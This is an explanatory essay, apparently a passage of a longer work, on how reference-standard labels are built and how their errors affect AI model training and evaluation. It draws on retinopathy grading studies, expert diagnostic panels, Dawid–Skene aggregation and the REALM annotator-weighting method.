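Three retina specialists graded 1,958 test photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs but took no part in the discussion. Of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade fully, the specialists agreed that 210 showed moderate or worse diabetic damage.

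The table compares each grader with the consensus. Sensitivity and specificity are for moderate or worse disease.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% | 0.91 |
| Majority of specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |
| Ophthalmologist A | 75.2% | 99.1% | 0.84 |
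| Ophthalmologist B | 74.9% | 97.9% | 0.80 |
| Ophthalmologist C | 76.4% | 97.5% | 0.82 |
| Majority of ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% | 0.87 |

The weighted kappa takes account of how far apart two grades are:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of photographs to which one rater gives grade $i$ and the other grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. A disagreement of one grade counts as 1, a disagreement of two grades counts as 4, and calling a proliferative eye healthy counts as 16.

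The specialists' majority vote missed 25 photographs showing moderate or worse disease, 11.9% of such cases, which were identified only when the specialists discussed them. Some of the difference could come from how they defined the grades, because they agreed on more precise definitions as they went along and said they had been more exact than in everyday practice. But in 22 of the 25 photographs, the majority had recorded no retinopathy at all, which looks more like an oversight than a dispute about where moderate disease begins.

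The three specialists' majority vote caught almost exactly the share of cases expected if their misses were independent, about 87%. But a vote ignores a lesion that only one of the three has noticed, while in a discussion that person can point it out to the others. Adjudication changed 113 of the 1,813 grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

During adjudication, the specialists discussed only photographs on which they disagreed, so the consensus missed any lesion that all three had overlooked. Comparing the specialists with a consensus they reached themselves also slightly inflates their scores. The ophthalmologists did not have this advantage, and individually they did about as well as two of the three specialists. Adding their votes to the specialists' did not help. A majority vote of all six missed 32 cases, possibly because six voters can tie.

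### The ophthalmologists' mistakes

A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus and gave each a likely reason. These are the five most common:

| Reason | Photographs | Ophthalmologists too low | Ophthalmologists too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact (such as dust) or real lesion | 39 | 6 | 33 |
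| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or nothing | 19 | 15 | 4 |

Confusing haemorrhages with microaneurysms raised the grade about as often as it lowered it, so these mistakes largely cancel out over many photographs. Errors caused by artefacts were more clearly systematic. They nearly always made the ophthalmologists' grade too high, and Krause and colleagues point out that the same dust spot or lens flaw can appear in many photographs.

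A majority vote corrects only some missed microaneurysms. It helps when different graders overlook different ones, but not when most of them overlook the same faint one. Graders rarely report microaneurysms that aren't there, so false positives don't offset the misses.

### A model that learned from ordinary grades

The training set had 1,665,151 eye photographs from 238,610 people. Most of the grades came from EyePACS, a screening network whose graders look at three photographs of an eye and give the eye a single grade. Krause and colleagues copied that grade to all three photographs, so a label could be wrong for a photograph even when the grader was right about the eye. Ophthalmologists had graded a smaller part of the set for an earlier Google model.

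The new model learned to predict the EyePACS grade and the ophthalmologists' grade as separate outputs, so it did not have to treat them as equivalent. *Who Said What* (2017) goes further and models each doctor's labels separately instead of first merging them into one diagnosis, and finds that this improves classification.

The retina specialists also adjudicated another 3,737 photographs, equal in number to about 0.22% of the training set. The researchers used these to choose the model's design and settings, such as input image size, and to set the thresholds that turn its probabilities into grades, but never to train it. The program first checks whether the probability of proliferative disease exceeds a threshold, then does the same for severe, moderate and mild disease, and grades the photograph as healthy if no threshold is exceeded.

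Setting thresholds with good labels can correct a mistake that most demonstrators make. Suppose graders notice a certain kind of faint haemorrhage only 40% of the time, and wrongly report it in 2% of eyes that have none. A model that copies them perfectly gives a probability of 40% when the haemorrhage is present and 2% when it is absent. If the model always gives the most probable answer, it misses every one of these haemorrhages. With a threshold of 20%, it catches them all. The model learns to distinguish the two kinds of photograph from the ordinary grades, and a few hundred adjudicated grades are enough to set the threshold.

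The chess models could not benefit in this way, because they had no outside evidence that a less popular move was better. *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (Hsu, Luo and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point about glaucoma, another eye disease. Even when fewer than half of the graders would call a photograph positive, the exact share helps predict its grade under a better standard.

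On the test photographs, the model's weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of the individual ophthalmologists and specialists. It missed six of the 210 moderate or worse cases, while the ophthalmologists' majority decision missed 34. But it also produced 123 false alarms, compared with 31 for the majority decision, because Krause and colleagues had set its thresholds low to suit a screening test. Across different thresholds, it performed about as well as an individual doctor.

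The study did not compare the EyePACS graders with the consensus, so it is hard to say whether the model surpassed its demonstrators. The model did match specialists, though it learned almost entirely from people who were not retina specialists.

### How much the adjudicated labels contributed

Krause and colleagues measured the improvement over the earlier Google model by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photograph with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for moderate or worse disease:

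| Reference standard | Earlier model | Earlier model, larger images | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Adjudicated consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The share of pairs the model ranked wrongly, judged against the adjudicated standard, fell from 5.8% to 1.4%. The published abstract of *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* gives the starting AUC as 0.934 instead of 0.942, which makes the improvement slightly larger.

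Krause and colleagues conclude that adjudicating a small set of photographs substantially improved the model. They may well be right, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adjudication. Larger images alone account for 0.018 of the 0.044 increase. The area of each image grew nearly sevenfold, so a microaneurysm that had filled one pixel or less now covered about seven. The other 0.026 came from several changes made together: many more training photographs, a newer network design, five grades instead of a yes-or-no answer, and a wider search for good settings.

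The adjudicated labels guided that search, but the researchers did not repeat it with ordinary labels. Even their reconstruction of the earlier model used the tuning photographs to decide when to stop training, so the study had no model developed without them for comparison. The researchers also did not test whether training on adjudicated grades would help, leaving that to future work.

There is better evidence that good labels help developers make the right choices. In Krause and colleagues' tests for mild or worse disease, larger images seemed to raise the AUC by less than about 0.01 when the majority vote was the standard, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 when the adjudicated grade was the standard. This is probably because the larger images let the model detect microaneurysms that the majority had missed, and these detections were false alarms by the majority standard. A team that relied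 on the vote might have decided that larger images weren't worth the extra computation. Adjudication also narrowed the uncertainty around each result, which made real improvements easier to recognise.

### Thailand's regional graders

Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes. Its national screening programme reached fewer than half of those people each year in the years before the study. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the same model on photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 health regions in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. In each region, one of the programme's graders (an ophthalmologist, a nurse or a technician) graded the same photographs.

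The table gives the results for moderate or worse disease, first as measured and then with a correction for photographs that nobody adjudicated.

| | Regional graders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, as measured | 73.4% | 96.8% |
| Specificity, as measured | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Sensitivity, corrected | 61.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity, corrected | 95.9% | 93.4% |

The correction is large because retina specialists mainly reviewed cases in which the grader and the model disagreed about referable disease. If the two agreed, their shared grade usually counted as correct, so a case that both had missed did not count as a miss. The specialists also checked a random 5% of the agreed cases and accepted 96.2% of the grades. Even a small error rate could still mean many missed cases, because most of the photographs were of healthy or mildly affected eyes. If the grader and the model had both passed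 20,000 photographs and were wrong about 3% of them, that would add 600 missed cases to the roughly 3,100 known ones.

After the correction, the model's sensitivity was about 25 points higher than the graders', so its advantage does not depend on this shortcut. The model's sensitivity also varied less across regions, from 89% to 99%, compared with 41% to 91% for the graders. Of 602 photographs with severe or proliferative disease, the graders would have failed to refer 73 and the model 20.

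*Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper with slightly different figures, shows that the graders and the model erred in opposite directions. Of 2,481 moderate cases, the graders rated 729 as mild or healthy. The model rated only 72 that way, but it rated 525 as severe. The researchers suggest that people may be more reluctant than a model to commit to a diagnosis.

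Some features of the study favoured the model. Many of the disputed photographs were ambiguous, and the specialists tended to settle on the more serious grade, which helps a model with low thresholds. The study also excluded photographs that either the grader or the model marked ungradable, and patients with certain other retinal diseases. The Thai graders had not supplied the model's training labels, so the study shows only that the model could outperform people who do the same job as its demonstrators.

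### Can a few excellent labels replace many ordinary ones?

Hsu and colleagues had 70,000 photographs, each graded for signs of glaucoma by one of 43 eye doctors and optometrists. They trained models on different parts of this set and tested them on 1,508 photographs that three glaucoma specialists had each graded.

To estimate which labels were trustworthy, they split the data in half, as Ye and colleagues' label refinement does, then trained a model on each half and had it predict the labels in the other. A label scored high if the model confidently predicted it and low if the model confidently predicted a different one. A glaucoma specialist then regraded the 1,277 photographs with the lowest scores, without knowing why they had been chosen, and reversed the referral decision for 81% of them.

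| Training labels | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 70,000 | 0.954 |
| The 44,000 from glaucoma specialists | 0.941 |
| The 30,000 with the highest scores | 0.950 |
| The 10,000 with the highest scores | 0.917 |
| The 1,000 with the highest scores | 0.848 |
| The 30,000 with the lowest scores | 0.369 |

Training only on specialists' labels brought no benefit. The difference from the full set is within the margin of error, so it gives no reason to discard the other 26,000 labels. The AUC below 0.5 in the last row means the model ranked healthy eyes above diseased ones more often than not. The scores had selected labels that contradicted a reasonably good model, so these labels are far worse than a typical bad batch.

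Choosing the best 30,000 labels out of 70,000 saves no work if someone has to produce all 70,000 first. In a more practical test, Hsu and colleagues took 40,000 labels at random, discarded the 10,000 with the lowest scores, and trained a model on the rest. On three separate test sets, its AUC was within about 0.01 of the AUC of a model trained on all 70,000.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, looked at the same trade-off in language models. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a poor one, from a small language model, costs 10 cents. They trained Llama-3 8B on poor labels first and correct ones afterwards, and looked for the best mixture at each budget:

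| Budget | Best share of poor labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Poor labels were useful only when the budget was too small to buy enough correct ones. Larger models also seemed to need fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a broad test of knowledge after fine-tuning on 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. Its earlier training may have prepared it for such questions, though.

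One would expect this if labels mostly bring out abilities a language model already has. Krause and colleagues' network had no comparable knowledge of retinas and had to learn what a microaneurysm looks like from the labelled photographs. 3,737 adjudicated labels would probably be too few for such a model to learn from, however accurate they were.

### Choosing a model with ordinary labels

Ordinary graders' labels can sometimes also guide development choices, such as when to stop training. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained models on retinopathy grades from community health workers and tested them against an expert consensus. With plain training, accuracy on the five grades peaked at 61.5% but fell to 46.4% by the end, as the model began to learn the workers' mistakes. When the researchers chose the stopping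 point using 400 other photographs graded by the health workers, accuracy was 59.4%, so choosing it with expert labels could have added only about two points.

With another training method, however, using the health workers' grades to decide when to stop training gave 47.7% when 59.5% was possible. Developers who have only ordinary labels can't tell which of these situations they are in.

That other method was one of ten that Ma and colleagues tested, all designed to cope with wrong labels. None of the ten beat plain training on these photographs when the researchers used the health workers' grades to decide when to stop training. Several of the methods treat a label as suspect if the model gives it a low probability, but severe retinopathy is rare, so correct labels for it also get low probabilities. One such method, Co-teaching, failed completely on the two most serious grades.

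### Where to spend the specialists' time

A wrong training label is one of more than a million, and other labels may offset it. Each tuning label has more influence, because developers use only a few thousand of them to choose the final model's design, settings and thresholds. A systematic error in those labels biases all of these choices in the same direction. Errors in the test labels are worse in one respect, because no later step can reveal them.

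Adjudicating only the tuning and test photographs is also much cheaper. If an adjudicated grade costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, Krause and colleagues' 5,695 adjudicated photographs would cost about 7% as much as the ordinary grades for the training set. Adjudicating the training set would cost 20 times as much as those ordinary grades. Hsu and colleagues say developers mostly keep adjudication for tuning and testing because it is expensive.

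The approach can't supply knowledge missing from the training labels. A low enough threshold can catch a lesion that graders notice 40% of the time, but not one they never mark, because the labels don't train the model to give that lesion a higher probability than healthy tissue. If ordinary graders consistently misread a feature, specialists should spend at least some of their time relabelling training examples that show it.

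Developers can also save specialists' time by testing on a set with a larger share of eyes that need referral. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a hospital that needed to measure its system's sensitivity to within about five percentage points either way. About 7% of its patients' eyes needed referral, so a random sample would have had to include 1,265 eyes. The team instead selected 492 eyes, of which 18% needed referral. Either sample would have included about 89 eyes that needed referral, and that number determines how precisely a test can measure sensitivity. The smaller sample gave the hospital's three ophthalmologists less than half as much to grade.

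## Expert panels: how diagnostic studies decide what counts as the truth

The retina specialists could settle a disagreement by looking at the same photograph together, but many diagnoses depend on more than one photograph or test. Doctors recognise Alzheimer's disease mainly from a patient's history, memory and gradual decline, so researchers evaluating a new test for it must first decide which of their patients have it.

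A study can use a fixed rule that combines several tests, such as counting a patient as infected if either a culture or a genetic test is positive. The rule applies the same criteria to every patient, but it can use only a few kinds of information. Researchers therefore often ask a panel of experts to review everything known about each patient and decide on a diagnosis. The panel's diagnosis becomes the reference standard, and if an AI model learns from these diagnoses, the panel is also its demonstrator.

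### How researchers build a panel

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, searched the medical literature up to May 2012 and found 81 studies that used a panel in this way. More than a third were about psychiatric disorders, half of them dementia, and many of the others were about heart or lung disease. The median number of patients per study was 153.

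| Choice | What the studies did | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experts | Two in 46%, three in 29%, at most nine | 63 of 81 |
| Fields of expertise | More than one in 61%, at most six | 61 of 81 |
| Results hidden from the panel | At least one test result in 60% | 53 of 81 |
| Possible answers | Only "present" or "absent" in 57% | 58 of 81 |
| What to do about disagreement | Discussion, another expert, more information or a vote | 29 of 81 |

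Bertens and colleagues think two or three experts is rather few, because researchers need a panel only when the diagnosis is difficult. A panel of two also can't have a majority, so it needs another way to settle disagreements. Panels reached a joint decision in 51 studies and combined the experts' separate opinions in 17. In 22 studies the whole panel judged only some of the patients, usually the difficult ones.

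Most panels learned about the patient's history or physical examination, about half saw the results of scans, and about a quarter knew how the patient had fared later. The experts nearly always worked from written summaries, and they also saw original material, such as the scans themselves, in only nine studies. If whoever writes the summary leaves out a symptom, every expert on the panel will miss it, so one person's slip can become a systematic error that neither a vote nor a discussion will correct.

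Readers often can't judge these choices because the studies don't describe them. Bertens and colleagues found that 67 of the 81 studies left out key information about the panel, and that reporting had not improved over time. The word "consensus" was particularly unclear. Some researchers meant that the experts talked until they agreed, while others seemed to mean only that there had been a panel. Only 17 gave any figure for how well the experts agreed or how repeatable their decisions were.

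In *The LEADING guideline*, Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) have since listed 20 things that such studies should report, including the experts' training and how they reached agreement. The researchers checked 30 randomly chosen published studies and found that, on average, a third of these items were missing.

### Unanimity, votes, arbiters and discussion

Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. All three agree in 52% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. In the other 48%, they split two to one, and the majority is right 80% of the time. The quality of the reference standard therefore depends on how the researchers handle the split cases.

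| Rule | Cases that get an answer | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only unanimous answers | 52% | 98% |
| Take a majority vote | 100% | 90% |
| Let a senior doctor, right 90% of the time, decide split cases | 100% | 94% |

The senior doctor's figure is probably too high, because cases on which three doctors disagree are likely to be harder than average for a fourth. All three figures would be lower if the doctors made some of the same mistakes.

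Mor, Paz and colleagues (2023), in *Bacterial vs viral etiology of fever*, used both unanimity and majority voting to test a blood score that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections. Three paediatricians separately classified 287 feverish children from their full records, including what happened to them afterwards. All three agreed on 214 children, and a majority agreed on another 39. The other 34 had no clear diagnosis, so the researchers left them out.

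Choi, Kim and colleagues' *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* (2026) tested a program that looks for a serious type of heart attack in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Five emergency specialists voted on each recording, with a cardiologist as arbiter if there was no majority. But the study's main question was yes-or-no, so five votes would always produce a majority, and the cardiologist should have had nothing to decide on that question.

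Elsewhere, the same paper describes a different panel, in which two physicians discussed their disagreements and a third, more senior physician stepped in if necessary. The program detected 58 of the 60 heart attacks in the comparison, and the treating doctors detected 41. A reader can't tell which panel identified the 60.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, van Wijnen, Gans and colleagues (2020) studied 101 people who had fainted or nearly fainted, and sent the 42 less straightforward cases to a cardiologist, a neurologist and an internist. The three agreed on 19 cases from written summaries alone and met to discuss the other 23. Seven patients still had no diagnosis at the end.

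### Two panels, the same patients

For a panel's answers to serve as the truth, a second panel of similar experts should give much the same answers. Smith, Takwoingi and colleagues (2018), in *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, tested this for a disorder of the tube that equalises pressure in the middle ear. They divided six international experts into two panels of three and had both panels judge the same 20 patients. The panels could answer that the tube opened too little, that it was too open, or that the patient had some other problem.

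The panels agreed on 15 of the 20 patients, for a kappa of 0.55. With so few patients, the true kappa could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. At least one panel must have been wrong about each of the other five patients, so at least five of the panels' 40 diagnoses were wrong. A perfect test would have scored at most 87.5% on average against these two panels, and less if the panels shared any mistakes.

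Smith and colleagues had decided beforehand how to resolve such conflicts. A diagnosis that three experts had reached separately overrode one that had needed discussion, and a consensus after discussion overrode a two-to-one vote. The researchers excluded two patients whom these rules left without a diagnosis.

Two panels can also agree because they rely on the same poor evidence. In this study, the diagnosis of a blocked tube closely followed the patients' symptoms but was only weakly related to measurements of whether the tube opened. More panels of the same kind would probably have relied on symptoms too.

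### From 52% to 94% agreement

Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, measured how much discussion changes a panel's answers. Three experts in neurology, geriatrics and psychiatry assessed 11 patients from a memory clinic. Each expert first worked alone, using medical histories, brain scans, memory tests and two years of follow-up. They then met to discuss the cases they disagreed on, and a facilitator made sure everyone could speak.

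| Question | Patients with full agreement before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the impairment? | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| What is the most likely cause? | 7 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Did the patient get worse over two years? | 4 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Average | 52% | 94% |

The experts' average confidence in their answers was 85% before the meeting and 85% after it.

Agreement can rise for reasons other than greater accuracy. The three doctors in the earlier example also start with 52% agreement. If the odd one out always gives in to the other two, agreement rises to 100% and accuracy is 90%, the same as a vote would have achieved without a meeting. If everyone always gives in to the most persuasive doctor, agreement also reaches 100%, but accuracy is only 80%. A discussion that led everyone to the truth would produce 100% agreement too, so the agreement figures alone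 don't show which of the three happened.

Experts' agreement is much better evidence when they reach it separately, because independent judges are unlikely to make the same mistake. Once they have talked, their opinions are no longer independent, so three matching answers may contain little more information than one. This is a good reason to record each expert's opinion before the meeting, as Handels and colleagues did.

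Some of the new agreement in the dementia study came from settling what the questions meant. The experts discussed how much a patient had to decline to count as getting worse. If an expert thought a patient had both Alzheimer's disease and damaged blood vessels, the researchers counted the answer as whichever of the two helped the panel agree. This rule may be sensible, but it removes a disagreement without showing who was right.

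Only one of the three experts thought they had enough information for a diagnosis, and one felt that the panel members had not shared equally in the discussion. The members' clinical experience ranged from one year to more than ten, which may explain the imbalance.

The unchanged confidence is harder to interpret. If the experts had learned something decisive from each other, they would probably have become more certain. Perhaps they mostly replaced one fairly confident opinion with another. The study had no independent check on the diagnoses, such as a brain autopsy, so nobody knows whether the final diagnoses were more accurate than the first ones.

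Handels and colleagues cite an earlier dementia study in which a majority vote was about as accurate as a forced consensus. But the retina specialists did better after discussion than by voting, probably because one of them could point out a lesion to the others. Discussion may add less when everyone has the same facts but weighs them differently.

### When the panel sees the test result

A panel's diagnosis is a poor check on a test if the experts used that test to make the diagnosis. This problem is called incorporation bias. Suppose a test's result is decided by a coin toss. A panel can diagnose 70 of 100 patients from other evidence, but for the other 30 it accepts the test's result. The test will match the panel on about 35 of the 70 by luck and on all 30 of the rest, so it will seem about 65% accurate.

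One remedy is to hide the test result from the panel, as 23 of the studies in Bertens and colleagues' review did. Another 21 showed the panel everything, including the test result. If the test is informative, hiding its result leaves the panel with less evidence, so the panel makes more mistakes. As a compromise, two studies had the panel make one diagnosis before seeing the result and another after. The difference between the two diagnoses shows how much the test influenced the experts.

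A test can also influence its reference standard less directly. The paediatricians in Mor and colleagues' study saw laboratory results but not the blood score. Those results may well have included C-reactive protein, a routine measure of inflammation and one of the three proteins used to calculate the score. If so, the experts and the score would have tended to make some of the same mistakes.

The fainting study by Van Wijnen and colleagues used the diagnoses it was testing to help determine which were correct. It compared the emergency doctors' usual practice with a standardised examination by a research physician. If both diagnoses matched a fairly certain diagnosis a year later, the researchers counted them as correct without consulting the panel. They did this for 59 of the 101 patients. For these patients, a mistake shared by all three diagnoses would have been counted as correct.

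The emergency doctors were right for 65% of all the patients, and the research physician was right for 80%. If six of the 59 automatic successes were mistakes, the true figures would be 59% and 74%. The shortcut can therefore make both look more accurate than they were, but it can't explain the difference between them, which comes entirely from the 42 patients the panel reviewed.

### Leaving out the unclear cases

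Cases that experts can't agree on are often hard for a test too, so leaving them out tends to make the test look better. Suppose a test is right for 95% of patients with a clear diagnosis and 60% of those with an unclear one. If the unclear cases make up a quarter of the total and the researchers drop them, they will report 95% accuracy, but the test is right for only about 86% of all patients.

Mor and colleagues' main analysis included only infections that the panel classified unanimously, and the blood score detected 16 of the 18 bacterial ones. A majority of the panel, but not all of it, classified another 10 infections as bacterial. The unanimity rule therefore excluded 36% of the infections that a majority classified as bacterial, compared with 13% of those classified as viral. Missing a bacterial infection is usually the more serious mistake, and these exclusions left fewer cases in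 which it could be observed.

The score did about as well when the researchers included the majority decisions, but they still had to leave out the 34 children without a diagnosis, which they name as a limitation. They also excluded inconclusive scores. Without these, the score's specificity was 92%, but it gave a clear and correct answer for only 83% of the children whom the panel unanimously diagnosed with a viral infection.

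Van Wijnen and colleagues instead kept the seven patients whom the panel could not diagnose, so no diagnosis of those patients could count as correct. Without them, the emergency doctors' accuracy would have been 70% instead of 65%, and the research physician's 86% instead of 80%. Neither approach shows how often the doctors were right about the seven, but reporting the results both ways shows how much the choice affects measured accuracy.

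### Estimating the answers and the errors together

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight, although some are better than others. It would be easy to give the better ones more weight if the right answers were known, but then nobody would need the experts. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way around this problem, which estimates the answers and the experts' error rates in turn:

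1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for each case.
2. Compare each expert with the provisional answers to estimate how often that expert makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability of each possible answer in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the provisional answers, until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true answer is $k$, when $R$ experts have answered $y_1, \dots, y_R$, is proportional to

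$$p_k \prod_{r=1}^{R} \pi^{(r)}_{k,\,y_r}$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimated share of cases whose true answer is $k$, and $\pi^{(r)}_{k,\,y_r}$ is the probability that expert $r$ answers $y_r$ when the truth is $k$. Each expert has a separate error rate for each true answer, because a doctor who rarely misses a disease may still raise many false alarms.

This small example assumes, for simplicity, that each doctor has a single error rate and that "yes" and "no" are equally common. Doctors A, B and C judge ten patients. A agrees with the majority vote on nine of them, and B and C on seven each, so the first estimates of their accuracy are 90%, 70% and 70%.

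| Doctors' answers | Patients | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 3 | 98% | 96% |
| A and B against C | 3 | 90% | 90% |
| A and C against B | 3 | 90% | 90% |
| B and C against A | 1 | 38% | 25% |

For the last patient, the relative probability that A is right and the other two are wrong is $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.081$. The relative probability of the opposite is $0.1 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.049$. The chance that A is right is therefore $0.081/0.130$, or 62%, so A's diagnosis overrules those of the two less accurate doctors. Later rounds raise A's estimated accuracy until A counts as always right and the other two as right 60% of the time. Ten patients are far too few to justify so much trust in A, so in practice the method needs much more data.

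The calculation multiplies the experts' probabilities together, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose instead that A is right about all ten patients, while B and C had the same teacher and make the same three mistakes. The majority vote matches B and C every time, so the method estimates that they are always right and that A is right only 70% of the time, which is the reverse of the truth. Further rounds don't help, because the method now gives B and C no chance of being wrong about the three disputed patients.

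Smith and colleagues used a closely related method, latent class analysis, with tests in place of doctors. They estimated that 32% of their patients had a blocked Eustachian tube, compared with the panels' 49%. They chose tests that work in different ways, because tests that err on the same patients would skew the results, as B and C did.

They offer two explanations for the gap. The experts may have diagnosed the disorder too often because its symptoms are vague, or the tests may have missed patients whose tubes are blocked only some of the time. We can't tell from the statistics which is right, because the method finds whatever the tests have in common. If all the tests measure whether the tube opens on the day of the test, a patient who has trouble only on flights will count as healthy.

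### Learning which annotators to trust during fine-tuning

The Dawid–Skene method can also clean up labels before an AI model learns from them, but it needs several labels for each example. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate how reliable each annotator is while they fine-tune the model, so one label per example is enough. They only need to know which annotator gave which label. If there are $K$ possible answers, the method assumes that annotator $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

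$$P(y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p_\theta(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's own probability for that answer. In other words, the annotator answers as the model would with probability $\beta_i$ and otherwise guesses. Training adjusts the model and every $\beta_i$ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of only 5%. If $\beta_i$ is 0.9, the chance that this label is not a guess is $0.045/0.070$, or 64%. If $\beta_i$ is 0.1, the chance is $0.005/0.230$, or 2%. The label's influence on the model is proportional to this chance, whereas ordinary SFT would give both labels full weight. A surprising answer can therefore still change the model if the annotator is reliable, but it has almost no effect if the annotator is unreliable.

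The researchers tested REALM on four datasets labelled by real annotators. WikiAttack and WikiToxicity contain comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, SentPolarity contains sentences from film reviews, and GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The table shows the accuracy of a language model with 250 million parameters when it could use all the labels for each example.

| Training labels | WikiAttack | WikiToxicity | SentPolarity | GoEmotions |
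|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels, ordinary SFT | 84.6% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 61.3% |
| Majority vote | 84.9% | 66.6% | 86.7% | 61.6% |
| Dawid–Skene | 91.6% | 69.9% | 88.6% | 60.6% |
| REALM | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.3% | 61.5% |
| Correct labels | 96.3% | 74.4% | 90.8% | 70.2% |

REALM was best on the first three datasets, and its advantage was larger when each example had only one label. With one label per example, it reached 92.4% on WikiAttack, compared with 84.7% for ordinary SFT. It made no real difference on GoEmotions, because the trained annotators were all about equally good.

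However, these conditions suited REALM because, for each collection, Ghiasvand and colleagues used only the annotators who agreed most and least often with the correct answers, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 for WikiAttack. REALM would probably help less with an ordinary group, which would include many people in between.

In tests with simulated annotators, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 comparisons, by five points on average. The hardest test had one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right 10% of the time. When all three labelled every question in a four-option science quiz, the model scored 44.9% with ordinary SFT and 56.6% with REALM. With Dawid–Skene labels it scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

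Dawid–Skene fails here even though the two bad annotators choose their wrong answers independently. Each is right only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and they mostly choose among the same three wrong options. They therefore agree with each other on 28% of questions, but each agrees with the good annotator on only 12%. Because the method relies only on agreement, it gives the bad annotators more weight.

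REALM probably avoids this problem because the language model has knowledge from pretraining. If pretraining has made the right answers somewhat more probable, the good annotator's labels fit the model better from the start. This would help explain why REALM's average advantage in this simulation, with one label per question, grew from 6.7 points for the smallest model to 17.3 for the largest, although Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the growth to the larger models' greater capacity. If this explanation is right, REALM may mistake annotators who share a misconception with the model for experts, because their wrong labels will fit the model well. The experiments did not test this directly.

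The reliability estimates ranked the annotators correctly in every simulation with three annotators, but they are not accurate measurements. On two-option questions, an annotator who was right 90% of the time got a $\beta_i$ of just 0.28 in the hardest simulation. Each annotator also gets a single value for a whole task, so a doctor who is excellent on heart conditions and poor on skin conditions would get a middling value unless the developers treated the two subjects as separate tasks. Because the formula works only with a fixed list of possible answers, developers can't yet use it to decide whose written answers a model should learn from.

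## When the reference standard is worse than the model being tested

Adjudication, panels and methods such as REALM reduce the mistakes in a set of labels but rarely remove them all. The mistakes left in a test's labels hardly matter while the model makes far more of its own. As the model improves, though, a growing share of its apparent errors are really errors in the reference standard.

### How mistakes in the reference change a score

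On a yes-or-no question, a model and a reference give the same answer if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the model is right with probability $a$, the reference is right with probability $r$, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right with probability $ar$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-r)$, so the model's measured score is

$$ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

If $r$ is 0.9, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The scores rank the models correctly, but the gaps between them are too small, because each point of true accuracy adds only $2r-1$ points to the score, or 0.8 here. If $r$ is 0.6, each point adds just 0.2, and a test needs roughly 25 times as many questions as it would with perfect labels to detect the same improvement.

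Shared mistakes can also change the order. If the model and the reference are wrong together on a share $m$ of the questions, the score is

$$a + r - 1 + 2m$$

so each extra point of shared mistakes adds two points. The table again assumes a reference that is right 90% of the time.

| Model | Truly right | Wrong together with the reference | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90% |
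| Makes independent mistakes | 95% | 0.5% | 86% |
| Copies half of the reference's mistakes | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Copies the reference exactly | 90% | 10% | 100% |

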